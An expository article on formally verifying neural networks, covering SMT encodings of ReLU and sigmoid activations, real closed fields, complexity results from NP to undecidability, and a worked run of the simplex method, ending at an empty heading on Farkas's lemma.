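# Satisfiability modulo theories, real closed fields and the simplex method in neural network verification

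## Verification as a question about real numbers

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network behaves as required on every input in some set, or finding an input on which it misbehaves. Testing alone cannot provide such a proof because the sets are usually infinite, such as all the images that differ slightly from a given photograph, or all the flight situations in which another aircraft is far away. Verification tools instead express the network as a system of equations and inequalities over the real numbers, then run a decision procedure, an algorithm that determines whether the system has a solution. Which procedure will work depends on the arithmetic in the system. Linear constraints are the easiest, polynomials are much harder, and the exponential function leads to a problem in logic that was still open in 2023.

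People verify narrow properties of neural networks. Albarghouthi (2021) points out in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognise a cat in an image, which is why people train networks for the task. Without such a definition, nobody can prove that such a network is correct. But one can still state that a slightly brighter picture of the same cat should get the same label (a robustness property), or that a robot's controller should never steer towards an obstacle (a safety property). Albarghouthi and others in the field have argued that choosing the right properties may well be harder than checking them.

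### A network as a list of constraints

A feedforward network passes numbers from an input layer through one or more hidden layers to an output layer, without loops. Each hidden layer first applies an affine map: it multiplies the incoming values by fixed weights, sums them and adds a constant, the bias. It then applies an activation function to each result. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the solver of that name, writes the values of layer i as V_i = ReLU(W_i V_{i−1} + B_i), where W_i is the matrix of weights, B_i is the vector of biases and ReLU is the activation function. The output layer often applies only an affine map. Without activation functions the whole network would be a single affine map, so they account for everything else it can compute and for nearly all the difficulty of verifying it.

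The activation function that matters most here is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(b) = max(b, 0). If its input b is positive, the ReLU is in its active phase and its output f equals b. If b is negative, it is in its inactive phase and f is 0. At b = 0, both phases give f = 0.

A very small network will serve as the example throughout. It has one input x between −1 and 1, two ReLUs and one output:

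y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

For positive x, the left ReLU passes on x and the right one gives 0. For negative x, the left one gives 0 and the right one passes on −x, so the output is −x. The network therefore computes the absolute value |x|. Katz and colleagues explain their algorithm on a similar network, also with one input, two ReLUs and one output, whose output always equals its input.

### From a property to a query

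A property usually has the form "for every input that satisfies P, the output satisfies Q". A verifier cannot check every input one by one, so it looks for a violation instead. It combines the input constraints P, the equations of the network and the negation of Q into a query, and searches for real numbers that satisfy all of them together. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) calls a query satisfiable, or SAT, if such numbers exist and unsatisfiable, or UNSAT, if they do not. The property holds if the query is UNSAT, and any solution to a SAT query is a counterexample that shows the property fails.

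Katz and colleagues, for example, checked a property of prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The network scores each possible manoeuvre, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. As Albarghouthi states the property, if the intruder is at least 55,947 feet away, the aircraft's own velocity is at least 1145 and the intruder's is at most 60, then the score for doing nothing should be below 1500. The query keeps the three input conditions, adds the equations for the network's 300 ReLU nodes, and replaces the conclusion with its negation, that the score for doing nothing is at least 1500.

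Robustness can be encoded the same way. Suppose a network labels an image c as a cat, and the property is that no image whose pixels each lie within 0.1 of those of c gets the label "dog". The input constraints are −0.1 ≤ x_i − c_i ≤ 0.1 for each pixel i, and the negated property is that the dog score is at least as high as the cat score. For more than two classes, *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (2020) states the property as a requirement that every wrong class score lower than the true one. A single wrong class that scores at least as high as the true one violates this requirement, so a verifier can run a separate query for each wrong class, and the property holds if all of them are UNSAT.

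Two queries about the small network will recur. To write them out, give each ReLU an input variable b and an output variable f. Query A is:

- −1 ≤ x ≤ 1
- b₁ = x, b₂ = −x
- f₁ = ReLU(b₁), f₂ = ReLU(b₂)
- y = f₁ + f₂
- y ≥ 0.5

It comes from the property "the output always stays below 0.5", which is false because one solution is x = 0.75, b₁ = 0.75, b₂ = −0.75, f₁ = 0.75, f₂ = 0, y = 0.75. Anyone can check this by running the network on the input 0.75.

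Query B has the same constraints on the input and the network, but a different last line:

- −1 ≤ x ≤ 1
- b₁ = x, b₂ = −x
- f₁ = ReLU(b₁), f₂ = ReLU(b₂)
- y = f₁ + f₂
- y ≥ x + 0.5 and y ≥ −x + 0.5

The property behind query B is that, for every input, y is less than x + 0.5 or less than −x + 0.5. Since y = |x| equals x or −x, it cannot exceed both by 0.5 or more, so the query is UNSAT. Showing this requires an argument that covers every input, which no single run of the network provides. Producing such arguments automatically is the hard part of verification.

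### "And", "or" and the two phases of a ReLU

Queries A and B are each a conjunction, a list of constraints joined by "and", so every line must hold at once. A disjunction joins constraints by "or" and holds if at least one of them does. The difference matters for linear constraints because a conjunction of them always describes a convex set, meaning that if two points satisfy it, so does every point on the line segment between them.

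The graph of ReLU is not convex. The points (b, f) = (−1, 0) and (1, 1) both lie on it, but their midpoint (0, 0.5) does not, since ReLU(0) = 0. So no conjunction of linear constraints on b and f can describe a ReLU exactly. A disjunction can:

(b ≥ 0 and f = b) or (b ≤ 0 and f = 0)

This is the standard linear encoding, with one alternative per phase. It splits query B into four easy problems. If the left ReLU is active and the right one inactive, then y = x, and the constraint y ≥ x + 0.5 becomes 0 ≥ 0.5, which is impossible. If the phases are the other way round, then y = −x and the other constraint fails for the same reason. The ReLUs can both be active or both be inactive only at x = 0, where y = 0 and neither constraint holds. The query therefore has no solution.

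The encoding needs care at zero. Albarghouthi writes it as two implications: if b > 0 then f = b, and if b ≤ 0 then f = 0. Isac and colleagues instead print "if and only if", so that f = b exactly when b > 0, and f = 0 exactly when b ≤ 0. Taken literally, this version has no solution at b = 0, because f = 0 makes f equal to b although b is not positive. On the small network, a solver that used the formula as printed would return UNSAT for the query y ≤ 0, even though x = 0 is a solution, and would therefore certify a false property. The error is easy to fix and does not affect their theorems.

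### The vocabulary of SMT

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) deals with formulas like these, which connect statements about numbers with "and", "or" and "not". A theory fixes which symbols may appear in the basic statements, called atoms, and what those symbols mean. In the theory of real arithmetic, the variables stand for real numbers, and + and ≤ have their usual meaning. An SMT solver looks for values of the variables that make the formula true.

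Verification queries are normally quantifier-free, meaning that they do not contain "for all" or "there exists". A query is satisfiable if there exist values for all its variables that make it true, so "there exists" is implicit. The original property makes a claim about every input, but the query encodes its negation, that there exists an input violating the property, and so does not need "for all".

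Isac and colleagues define a verification algorithm as sound if its answers are always correct, and as complete if it terminates on every query. Neither property is much use alone, since a program that never answers is sound and one that always prints UNSAT is complete. Many practical tools stay sound but give up completeness by returning "unknown" on queries they cannot decide.

Both notions concern the network as a mathematical object over the real numbers. A computer running the network rounds its results, and Albarghouthi cites work showing that a network verified over the reals may not be robust in the computer's bit-level arithmetic.

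### Three kinds of arithmetic

Linear real arithmetic allows addition, comparison and multiplication by constants, so it includes 3x + 2y ≤ 7 but not xy ≤ 7. It can express the affine maps of a trained network because the weights are known numbers and only the inputs and neuron values are variables. It can also express ReLUs, as disjunctions. If all the constants in a formula are rational and the formula has a solution, then it has a rational solution, which a computer can store exactly.

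Polynomial arithmetic also allows variables to be multiplied together, so a query such as x² = 2 can have real solutions but no rational ones. The natural setting is a real closed field, an ordered field that satisfies the same first-order statements as the real numbers. (A field is a number system with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. A first-order statement can apply "for all" and "there exists" to numbers, but not to sets of numbers.) Equivalently, a real closed field is an ordered field in which every positive element has a square root and every polynomial of odd degree has a root. The real algebraic numbers, which are the real roots of polynomials with integer coefficients, form a real closed field, whereas the rationals do not. A polynomial query with rational constants therefore has a real solution exactly when it has a real algebraic one, which a computer can store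 exactly, for example as "the root of x² − 2 between 1 and 2".

In 1930 the logician Alfred Tarski found a method, published in 1948, that decides every first-order statement about real closed fields. Such a method always settles the question in a finite number of steps, as Tarski (1998) explains in *A Decision Method for Elementary Algebra and Geometry*, a reprint of the 1948 work. His method works by quantifier elimination, which replaces a formula containing "there exists" or "for all" with an equivalent one that contains neither. For example, "there exists an x with x² + px + q = 0" is equivalent to p² − 4q ≥ 0, where x no longer appears. In principle, Tarski's method can decide whether a network has a given property whenever polynomials can describe both. In practice, it needed too much computation for anything but quite trivial problems, according to Collins in *Quantifier Elimination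 for Real Closed Fields by Cylindrical Algebraic Decomposition*. Collins discovered a much more efficient method in 1973, which divides space into finitely many cells on which no polynomial in the formula changes sign.

In polynomial arithmetic a ReLU no longer needs an "or". *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (2018) replaces f = ReLU(b) with three constraints that must all hold:

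f(f − b) = 0, f ≥ 0, f ≥ b

A product is zero only if one of its factors is, so the equation forces f to be 0 or b. The inequalities then select the larger of the two. All three constraints are necessary. At b = −2, the equation alone would allow f = −2, which f ≥ 0 excludes. At b = 3, it would allow f = 0, which f ≥ b excludes. The constraints still encode the choice between the phases, but algebraically rather than logically.

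Polynomials also permit arguments that linear arithmetic cannot express. The small network satisfies y² = x², so y² − x² is 0. In query B, both y − x and y + x would have to be at least 0.5, so their product y² − x² would be at least 0.25. This contradiction refutes the query without considering phases.

*Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) still starts from the quadratic form of the ReLU. It also writes the input bounds l ≤ x ≤ u as a quadratic, (x − l)(x − u) ≤ 0, which for the small network is x² ≤ 1. Papers in this line then relax the polynomial system to a semidefinite programme rather than solving it exactly. A semidefinite programme is a convex optimisation problem that is easier to solve, but it may admit values that the network can never produce.

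Smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, σ(b) = exp(b)/(exp(b) + 1), and the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, require arithmetic with the exponential function. Isac and colleagues write f = σ(b) without division as (exp(b) + 1)·f = exp(b). Tarski asked whether any algorithm can decide all first-order statements of this arithmetic, and Isac and colleagues describe the question as open since the 1950s and still open in 2023. Albarghouthi calls the problem undecidable, but he is referring to arithmetic with exp, cos and log together. According to Isac and colleagues, logicians have proved undecidability for the real field with both exp and sine (and the constants log 2 and π), but the question remains open for exp alone.

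A verifier can still approximate the sigmoid. Albarghouthi uses the fact that the function always increases to bound it with linear constraints. For instance, if the input b lies between 0 and 1, the output f lies between 0.5 and 0.73, and similar bounds cover the rest of the line. Every input-output pair of the sigmoid satisfies these constraints, so UNSAT is still a proof. But a solution may be spurious. For example, b = 0.5 and f = 0.7 satisfy the constraints, although σ(0.5) is about 0.62. Albarghouthi calls such an encoding sound but incomplete, while Isac and colleagues apply those terms to algorithms. A verifier that reported SAT based on the spurious solution would be unsound in their sense, so it must first check the candidate on the real network.

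The table pairs each kind of arithmetic with its procedure. Linear arithmetic has two rows because the simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear constraints, handles only conjunctions.

| Arithmetic | Typical constraint | What it describes | Decision procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, "and" only | y = f₁ + f₂ | Affine maps, ReLUs whose phase is known | Simplex |
| Linear, with "or" | (b ≥ 0 and f = b) or (b ≤ 0 and f = 0) | ReLU networks | Simplex with case splits |
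| Polynomial | f(f − b) = 0 | ReLUs without "or", polynomial activations and properties | Cylindrical algebraic decomposition and its successors |
| With the exponential function | (exp(b) + 1)·f = exp(b) | Sigmoid and tanh networks | No complete procedure known as of 2023; approximation |

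## How the activation function sets the difficulty

The rows of the table above are ordered from easy to hard by computational complexity, which is how fast the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with the length of the input. Here the input is a description of the network and the constraints. Complexity is measured in the worst case, on the hardest query of each length, and a trained network may be much easier to verify than the hardest network of the same size. A hardness theorem therefore rules out an algorithm that is fast on every network, but it does not predict how long a tool will take on a particular one.

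Much of this literature uses the term "reachability" for the problem of deciding whether some allowed input can produce an output in a given set. If the set contains the forbidden outputs, this is a verification query.

### Affine networks

If a network has no activation functions and the constraints on its inputs and outputs are linear, the whole query is a linear programme (LP), a set of linear equations and inequalities. Algorithms exist that solve any LP in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the input's length. (The simplex method, in its usual forms, has no such guarantee, although it is fast in practice.)

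The distance used to define robustness can also take a query out of linear arithmetic. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) notes that linear constraints can describe the set of inputs within ε of a point c if distance means the largest absolute change in any coordinate or the sum of the absolute changes. For the sum, one adds a variable tᵢ for each coordinate with tᵢ ≥ xᵢ − cᵢ and tᵢ ≥ cᵢ − xᵢ, and requires the tᵢ to add up to at most ε. Euclidean distance gives the constraint Σ(xᵢ − cᵢ)² ≤ ε², which is quadratic even if the network is affine.

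### ReLU networks and the class NP

A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate, a piece of data of polynomial length that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and most researchers believe none exists.

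Katz and colleagues stated in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The claim is correct, but in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) found gaps in the proofs of both membership in NP and NP-hardness.

The first gap is in the proof of membership in NP. Katz and colleagues used the counterexample as the certificate, since anyone can check it by running the network. But a certificate must be short, and a real number can have infinitely many digits. Their proof gave no bound on how many digits a counterexample needs.

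Sälzer and Lange instead use the phases of the ReLUs as the certificate, which for query A would be "left ReLU active, right ReLU inactive". Once the phases are fixed, the rest of the query is an LP, which is solvable in polynomial time. The extended version, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022), also derives the missing bound. If an LP with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one of polynomial length. Every SAT query therefore has a counterexample of polynomial length, so the original certificate also works. The same paper extends the result to every piecewise linear activation function, with a certificate that consists of the linear piece each neuron uses.

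These certificates exist only for SAT queries, where the property fails. If the property holds, the query is UNSAT and a proof has to exclude every input. For query B, this meant checking all four combinations of phases. Unless NP = coNP, which most researchers think is false, some UNSAT queries have no short proof of any kind.

The difficulty comes from the number of possible phase combinations. A network with k ReLUs has at most 2ᵏ of them, and each one gives an LP. Sälzer and Lange point out that checking them all takes polynomial time if k stays below a fixed bound while the rest of the network grows. However, an ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which allow up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations.

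That number greatly overstates the work for many queries. The input constraints often force a ReLU into one phase, and many combinations of the remaining phases never occur together. For example, in a network with one input and one hidden layer, each ReLU changes phase at no more than one point, so k ReLUs divide the line into at most k + 1 pieces. The number of ReLUs alone is therefore a poor predictor of the running time on a particular network.

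### A logical puzzle inside a network

The other half of the proof shows that ReLU verification is NP-hard, by translating a known NP-complete problem called 3SAT into it. A 3SAT formula consists of clauses joined by "and", and each clause joins three true-or-false variables or their negations by "or". The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. Sälzer and Lange use this example:

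(X₀ or X₁ or X₂) and (not X₀ or X₁ or not X₂) and (not X₁ or X₂ or X₃)

The corresponding network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Small subnetworks called gadgets carry out the logic:

- not(x) = 1 − x
- or(x₁, x₂, x₃) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃)
- and(c₁, c₂, c₃) = c₁ + c₂ + c₃

On inputs of 0 and 1, the "or" gadget outputs 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. The "and" gadget adds up the clause results, so the query requires an output of 3. The input (0, 1, 1, 0) produces this output, so the formula is true when X₁ and X₂ are true and the other variables are false.

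But the inputs are real numbers, so every clause gadget can output 1 even when the formula is unsatisfiable. If every input is ½, for example, each clause adds up to 1.5 and its gadget outputs 1. The network itself has to restrict each input to 0 or 1, because linear constraints joined by "and" can only define convex sets, and the set containing just 0 and 1 is not convex.

Katz and colleagues added a gadget for this purpose, ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1), with a small constant ε. They claimed that, for x between 0 and 1, its output lies between 0 and ε only if x is within ε of 0 or 1. This is the second gap. With ε = 0.1 and x = 0.5, both ReLUs give 0, which is in the permitted range. Sälzer and Lange observe that the gadget in fact accepts every x between 0 and 1. Their replacement is

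bool(x) = ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½

This is the small network from the first section with its input and output shifted. It computes |x − ½| − ½, which is 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1. In a later version of their article, Katz and colleagues also repaired their gadget in a slightly different way, but still left out the bound on the length of counterexamples.

One hidden layer is enough for NP-hardness. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, Sälzer and Lange build a network with 2n + m ReLUs that computes

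y = Σᵢ |xᵢ − ½| − Σⱼ ReLU(1 − sⱼ)

Here sⱼ is the sum of the three terms in clause j, and each absolute value takes two ReLUs. The inputs range from 0 to 1, and the query is whether y can equal n/2. The first sum reaches n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1, and the second sum subtracts a positive amount whenever a clause is false. So y can equal n/2 exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

Verification remains NP-hard even if all weights and biases are limited to zero, one positive number and one negative number. Sälzer and Lange conclude that practical networks easily meet the requirements for hardness. This is true of the requirements on structure and weights, but it shows only that trained networks belong to a class that contains hard cases. The proof constructs hard cases by choosing weights that encode a logical puzzle, and it gives no reason to think that training produces such weights.

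### Polynomial activations and ∃ℝ

Suppose that each neuron squares its input instead of applying a ReLU. The network can then multiply, because

xz = ½((x + z)² − x² − z²)

This makes verification as hard as solving arbitrary polynomial equations over the real numbers. To see why, start with any system of polynomial equations and give each product its own variable, so that x³ = 2 becomes z = x² and xz = 2. All the equations are now at most quadratic. Use the variables as inputs to a network with one hidden layer of squaring neurons. Its outputs can be the differences between the two sides of each equation, here z − x² and xz − 2, and a query that requires every output to be 0 has a solution exactly when the original system does. (Linear terms can pass through the hidden layer because x = ½((x + 1)² − x² − 1).)

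The class for such problems is ∃ℝ, pronounced "exists R". *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow, 2024) defines it as the set of problems that can be translated in polynomial time into the existential theory of the reals, the problem of deciding whether some real numbers satisfy a given combination of polynomial equations and inequalities. Deciding whether polynomials with integer coefficients have a common real zero is ∃ℝ-complete, so it is among the hardest problems in the class. Strict inequalities can also be written as equations, since x < y holds exactly when some real z satisfies (y − x)z² = 1.

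∃ℝ contains NP because a true-or-false variable p can be replaced by a real number with the constraint "p = 0 or p = 1", which leaves the logic of the formula unchanged. Canny proved in the 1980s that ∃ℝ lies within PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. Nobody has proved that either inclusion is strict, although Schaefer and colleagues report that researchers usually consider NP = ∃ℝ unlikely.

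Certificate length is again the obstacle to placing ∃ℝ inside NP. The equations x₁ = 2, x₂ = x₁², x₃ = x₂² and so on describe repeated squaring, which a narrow network of squaring neurons performs in a forward pass. After forty squarings, the value has more than a trillion binary digits. Other systems have only irrational solutions. For ReLU networks, guessing the phases reduces the problem to an LP with short solutions, but nobody knows a comparable guess for polynomials.

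*Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow, 2021) shows how hard such problems can be with the example of packing eleven unit squares into the smallest possible square. A polynomial formula of modest size can express whether they fit without overlap for any given side length, but the smallest possible side length was known only to lie between about 3.788 and 3.878.

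Their main theorem also helps explain why verification of ReLU networks stays in NP. They show that finding weights that fit given data exactly is ∃ℝ-complete even if every activation function is the identity. The weights are unknown during training, and with two layers these unknowns multiply each other. Verification fixes the weights, so multiplication of unknowns can come only from the activation functions or the property. A polynomial property is enough to introduce it, since an affine network can copy its inputs to its outputs and the property can then impose polynomial equations on them.

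Squaring is the simplest case, and other smooth functions can be at least as hard. Isac and colleagues cite a proof that verifying networks with Gaussian or arctan activations is at least as hard as deciding formulas of real arithmetic. Polynomials cannot define either function exactly, so ∃ℝ gives no upper bound on the difficulty of verifying these networks.

Abrahamsen and colleagues treat their ∃ℝ-completeness result as only an indication of practical difficulty, because their proof uses architectures chosen to be difficult, requires an exact optimum and assumes exact arithmetic. The same caution applies to verification, since a trained network with polynomial activations need not contain anything like the equations in the proof.

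### Sigmoid, tanh and Tarski's exponential problem

No one knows whether an algorithm exists that decides every query about sigmoid and tanh networks. One direction of the link to Tarski's question, whether real arithmetic with exp is decidable, is straightforward. Both functions can be defined with exp, so a method that decides every statement of that arithmetic would also decide every query about these networks.

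Isac and colleagues prove the converse for networks that may combine ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU(x) = ln(ReLU(x) + 1). They show that a complete verifier for such networks, if one exists, can be used to decide arithmetic with the exponential function.

The first step is to build the natural logarithm out of the activation functions. For x ≥ 1, NLReLU(x − 1) is already ln(x). For x between 0 and 1, a query can ask for numbers a and b with σ(a) = x and tanh(b) = x, which gives it access to the inverse functions:

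- a = ln(x) − ln(1 − x)
- 2b = ln(1 + x) − ln(1 − x)
- NLReLU(x) = ln(1 + x)

In the combination a − 2b + NLReLU(x), everything cancels except ln(x).

Multiplication follows, because ln(pq) = ln(p) + ln(q) for positive p and q, and a case distinction handles zero and negative numbers. With multiplication and the logarithm, a query can also describe exp(1/(1 + x²)), a restricted exponential. This function is useful because the logicians Macintyre and Wilkie had shown that a method for deciding arithmetic with it would yield one for arithmetic with the full exponential. They also showed how to rewrite any statement about the restricted function using only "there exists", which is the form of a verification query.

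The proof needs NLReLU, which few networks use, and Isac and colleagues leave removing this requirement to future work. For networks with only ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, their paper therefore shows only that a positive answer to Tarski's question would make verification decidable. Verification of these networks might still be decidable even if arithmetic with exp is not.

Arithmetic with exp is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory, is true. The conjecture implies, roughly, that exponentials satisfy no algebraic equations beyond those that follow from the known rules for exp. This matters because a computer can show that two expressions differ by calculating enough digits, but it can't prove that they are equal that way. Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018) deduce in *Verisig* that, if the conjecture is true, reachability is decidable for sigmoid networks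 with any number of hidden layers, as long as the weights and biases are rational and the constraints are polynomial.

For a single hidden layer, a change of variables avoids the need for the conjecture. For example, a neuron that computes σ(2x) for x between 0 and 1 has output 1/(1 + z²), where z = e⁻ˣ ranges from 1/e to 1. This removes the exponential, so Tarski's method for polynomials applies. The substitution fails with a second hidden layer, because terms such as 1/(1 + z²) then appear inside new exponentials.

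The theorem applies only if each input ranges over an interval and the property constrains only the outputs. This rules out properties that compare the output with the input, such as the one behind query B. The theorem also requires e raised to each bias, and to each suitably scaled input bound, to be rational. Ivanov and colleagues call this last condition mild because an arbitrarily small adjustment of the parameters satisfies it. Taken literally, though, it excludes any stored network with a nonzero bias in its hidden layer, because computers store biases as rational numbers and e raised to a nonzero rational power is always irrational.

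This last condition is unnecessary if all the weights, biases and bounds are rational. Every constant in the polynomial formula is then an integer power of a single number t = e^(1/D), for some integer D. Tarski's method reduces the query to the signs of polynomials in t with integer coefficients. Since t is transcendental, such a polynomial is 0 only if all its coefficients are 0. Otherwise, calculating t to enough digits determines the polynomial's sign. Reachability for one hidden layer of sigmoids is thus decidable without assuming any conjecture.

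The same divide appears in training. Hankala, Hannula and colleagues (2023) prove in *Complexity of Neural Network Training and ETR* that training with sigmoids is algorithmically solvable if and only if the existential theory of the reals with the exponential function is decidable. They also show that training with sinusoidal activations is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case.

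### Allowing a tolerance

Most of the trouble with smooth activations comes from requiring exact answers. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) define a version of reachability with a tolerance δ. A verifier must answer "yes" if some output comes within δ of the target set, and "no" if every output is more than 2δ away. Either answer is acceptable in the remaining cases. If the target set contains the forbidden outputs, a "no" still proves the property, but a "yes" may be a false alarm caused by an output that comes close to the set without entering it.

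With this tolerance, verification is NP-complete for ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, arctan, Gaussian and many other activation functions, even if no layer has more than six neurons. A rounded input can serve as a certificate because these functions limit how much a small change in the input can change the output. Isac and colleagues cite an earlier, similar NP-completeness result for every Lipschitz-continuous activation function, meaning one whose slope is bounded. Exact verification of sigmoid networks may have no algorithm, but a small tolerance puts the problem in NP, the class that contains exact ReLU verification. Solvers can use this tolerance, although their running times are still exponential in the worst case because the problem is NP-complete.

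To connect such results with more complicated properties, Isac and colleagues show how to build a property into the network. Any combination of linear constraints with "and", "or" and "not" becomes a condition that one output be at least 0. For "a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0", the new output is

−ReLU(−a) − ReLU(−b)

which is 0 if both constraints hold and negative otherwise. In query B, a is y − x − 0.5 and b is y + x − 0.5. Because y = |x|, one of the two always equals −0.5, so the new output never rises above −0.5. The query therefore remains UNSAT with any tolerance below 0.5. A property that held only by a hair's breadth would not survive such a change.

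### Networks in a loop

All these results concern a network that runs once, but a network used as a controller runs in a loop, repeatedly reading the state of a physical system and choosing an action. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) prove in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* that reachability is undecidable for such loops, even with a ReLU network of fixed depth and a physical system that only passes the network's output back as its next input.

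Their proof makes the network imitate a two-counter machine, a simple computer with a numbered list of instructions and two counters that hold whole numbers. Each instruction adds 1 to a counter, subtracts 1 from it (stopping at 0), or jumps to another line if the counter is 0. The network takes the current line number and the two counters as inputs and outputs their values after one instruction. A loop feeds these back in as the next inputs. A ReLU computes the subtraction exactly, as ReLU(c − 1). Three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers are enough, with whole-number weights and a single starting state. No algorithm can decide for every two-counter machine whether it ever halts, so none can decide for every such network whether the loop ever reaches the final line.

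The problem remains undecidable even when every value stays between 0 and 1, unlike the counters, which can grow without limit. Bournez and colleagues simulate any Turing machine by iterating a network that has at most four neurons per layer and maps four numbers between 0 and 1 to four new ones. They store the machine's tape, a string of 0s and 1s, as the base-4 digits of a number, writing 1 for 0 and 3 for 1. A number whose first digit is 1 is then at most ½, and one whose first digit is 3 is at least ¾. This gap allows a continuous function, such as a ReLU network, to read the digit.

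Most points in the input region do not encode a tape, because their digits include 0 or 2. Without a safeguard, the network might reach the target from one of these points, so the fourth number serves as a flag. It starts at 0, rises as soon as the simulated machine reads an invalid digit, and never returns to 0.

How hard the problem is depends on the number of iterations allowed. Bournez and colleagues prove three results for these narrow ReLU networks:

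- With a limit of T steps, written so that the query's length grows in proportion to T, reachability is NP-complete. This amounts to joining T copies of the network into one deeper network.
- With T written in ordinary binary digits, it is NEXP-complete. A short query can now demand billions of steps, and no polynomial-time algorithm exists, whether or not P equals NP.
- With no limit, it is undecidable. A program can still check one more step at a time and will eventually find a violation if there is one, but it cannot always establish that there is none.

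The theorems of Bournez and colleagues show that verification gets harder with depth or the number of steps, at least in the worst case. Bournez and colleagues also read these results as showing that it does not get harder with width. That claim is too strong, since the hard networks that Sälzer and Lange constructed have a single hidden layer and become hard by growing wider.

The undecidability proofs also depend on unlimited memory, either counters of any size or numbers with any number of digits. A real controller stores its state in a fixed number of bits, so its loop has finitely many states. A program could in principle check them all, but there can be far too many to check in practice. Even a single run can be hard to verify at finite precision. Isac and colleagues cite a proof that verifying quantised networks, which compute with a limited number of bits, is PSPACE-hard for properties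 stated in terms of those bits.

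## How simplex decides a set of linear constraints

Once every ReLU in a query has a fixed phase, only linear equations and inequalities joined by "and" remain. The simplex method, which George Dantzig devised in 1947, decides whether such a set of constraints has a solution. Textbooks usually present it as an optimisation method for problems such as finding the cheapest diet that meets a list of nutritional requirements. When optimising, it first looks for any point that satisfies the constraints, then moves to better points until it can find no improvement.

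Verification needs only the first stage, as Katz and colleagues note. The task is to determine whether a solution exists, so there is nothing to maximise.

Most SMT solvers use a variant of simplex presented in *A Fast Linear-Arithmetic Solver for DPLL(T)* (Dutertre and de Moura, 2006). *Simplex with Sum of Infeasibilities for SMT* (King, Barrett and Dutertre, 2013) describes it as the core of linear reasoning in nearly every leading solver.

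### Equations, bounds and pivots

The variant accepts only two kinds of constraint: equations without a constant term, and bounds on single variables. Any other linear constraint has to be rewritten with a new variable, called a slack variable. For example, x + y ≥ 2 becomes the equation s = x + y and the bound s ≥ 2. The constraint 1 ≤ x + 3y ≤ 4 also needs just one slack variable, with a bound on each side. A neuron with a bias, such as b = 2x + 1, becomes s = b − 2x with 1 ≤ s ≤ 1. The whole problem then has the form

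A·V = 0 and l ≤ V ≤ u

where V lists the variables, each row of the matrix A holds the coefficients of one equation, and l and u are the lower and upper bounds, some of which may be infinite.

The solver keeps the equations in a tableau, in which each row expresses one variable in terms of others. The variables on the left-hand sides are called basic, and the others are called non-basic. The solver chooses values for the non-basic variables, and the equations then determine the basic ones. The solver also keeps an assignment, which gives every variable a current value. All values start at 0, which satisfies the equations because they have no constant terms.

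Two operations change this state. An update gives a non-basic variable a new value and recalculates the basic variables that depend on it. A pivot swaps a basic variable with a non-basic variable from its row. To do this, the solver solves the row's equation for the non-basic variable and substitutes the result into the other rows. Pivoting rewrites the equations without changing their solutions.

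Throughout the search, the assignment satisfies every equation, and every non-basic variable lies within its bounds. Only basic variables can be out of bounds. The solver repeats the following steps:

1. Find a basic variable that is out of bounds. If there is none, return SAT with the current assignment.
2. If the variable is too small, search its row for a non-basic variable that can raise it. This is either one with a positive coefficient that is below its upper bound, or one with a negative coefficient that is above its lower bound. If the basic variable is too large, search for one that can lower it.
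3. If no such variable exists, return UNSAT.
4. Otherwise, move the non-basic variable until the basic one reaches the bound it had broken. Pivot the two and go back to step 1.

Step 3 applies when every non-basic variable in the row is already at the bound that brings the basic variable closest to its allowed range. A basic variable below its lower bound is then as large as the bounds in its row allow, so no solution exists.

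### A worked example

The constraints x ≤ 0.5, y ≤ 1, s = x + y and s ≥ 2 have no solution, since x + y is at most 1.5. The table shows how simplex detects this when it processes the variables in the order x, y, s.

| State | Tableau | x | y | s | Broken bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | s = x + y | 0 | 0 | 0 | s ≥ 2 |
| After one pivot | x = s − y | 2 | 0 | 2 | x ≤ 0.5 |
| After two pivots | y = s − x | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | y ≤ 1 |

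At the start, s is 2 below its lower bound. Its row contains x with a positive coefficient, and x is below its upper bound, so the solver can raise s by increasing x. It moves x from 0 to 2, which brings s to 2, and pivots, making x basic. x now exceeds its upper bound of 0.5, but the algorithm allows basic variables to violate their bounds temporarily and will correct x in the next round.

In the row x = s − y, raising y lowers x, and y is still below its upper bound of 1. The solver raises y to 1.5, which lowers x to 0.5, and pivots again.

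Now y is too large, and its row is y = s − x. To lower y, the solver would have to lower s or raise x. But s is at its lower bound of 2 and x is at its upper bound of 0.5, so the solver returns UNSAT. The conflict consists of the bounds x ≤ 0.5, y ≤ 1 and s ≥ 2.

If the bound were s ≥ 1.2 instead of s ≥ 2, the same two pivots would give x = 0.5, y = 0.7 and s = 1.2. All three values are within their bounds, so the answer would be SAT.

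### Farkas's lemma

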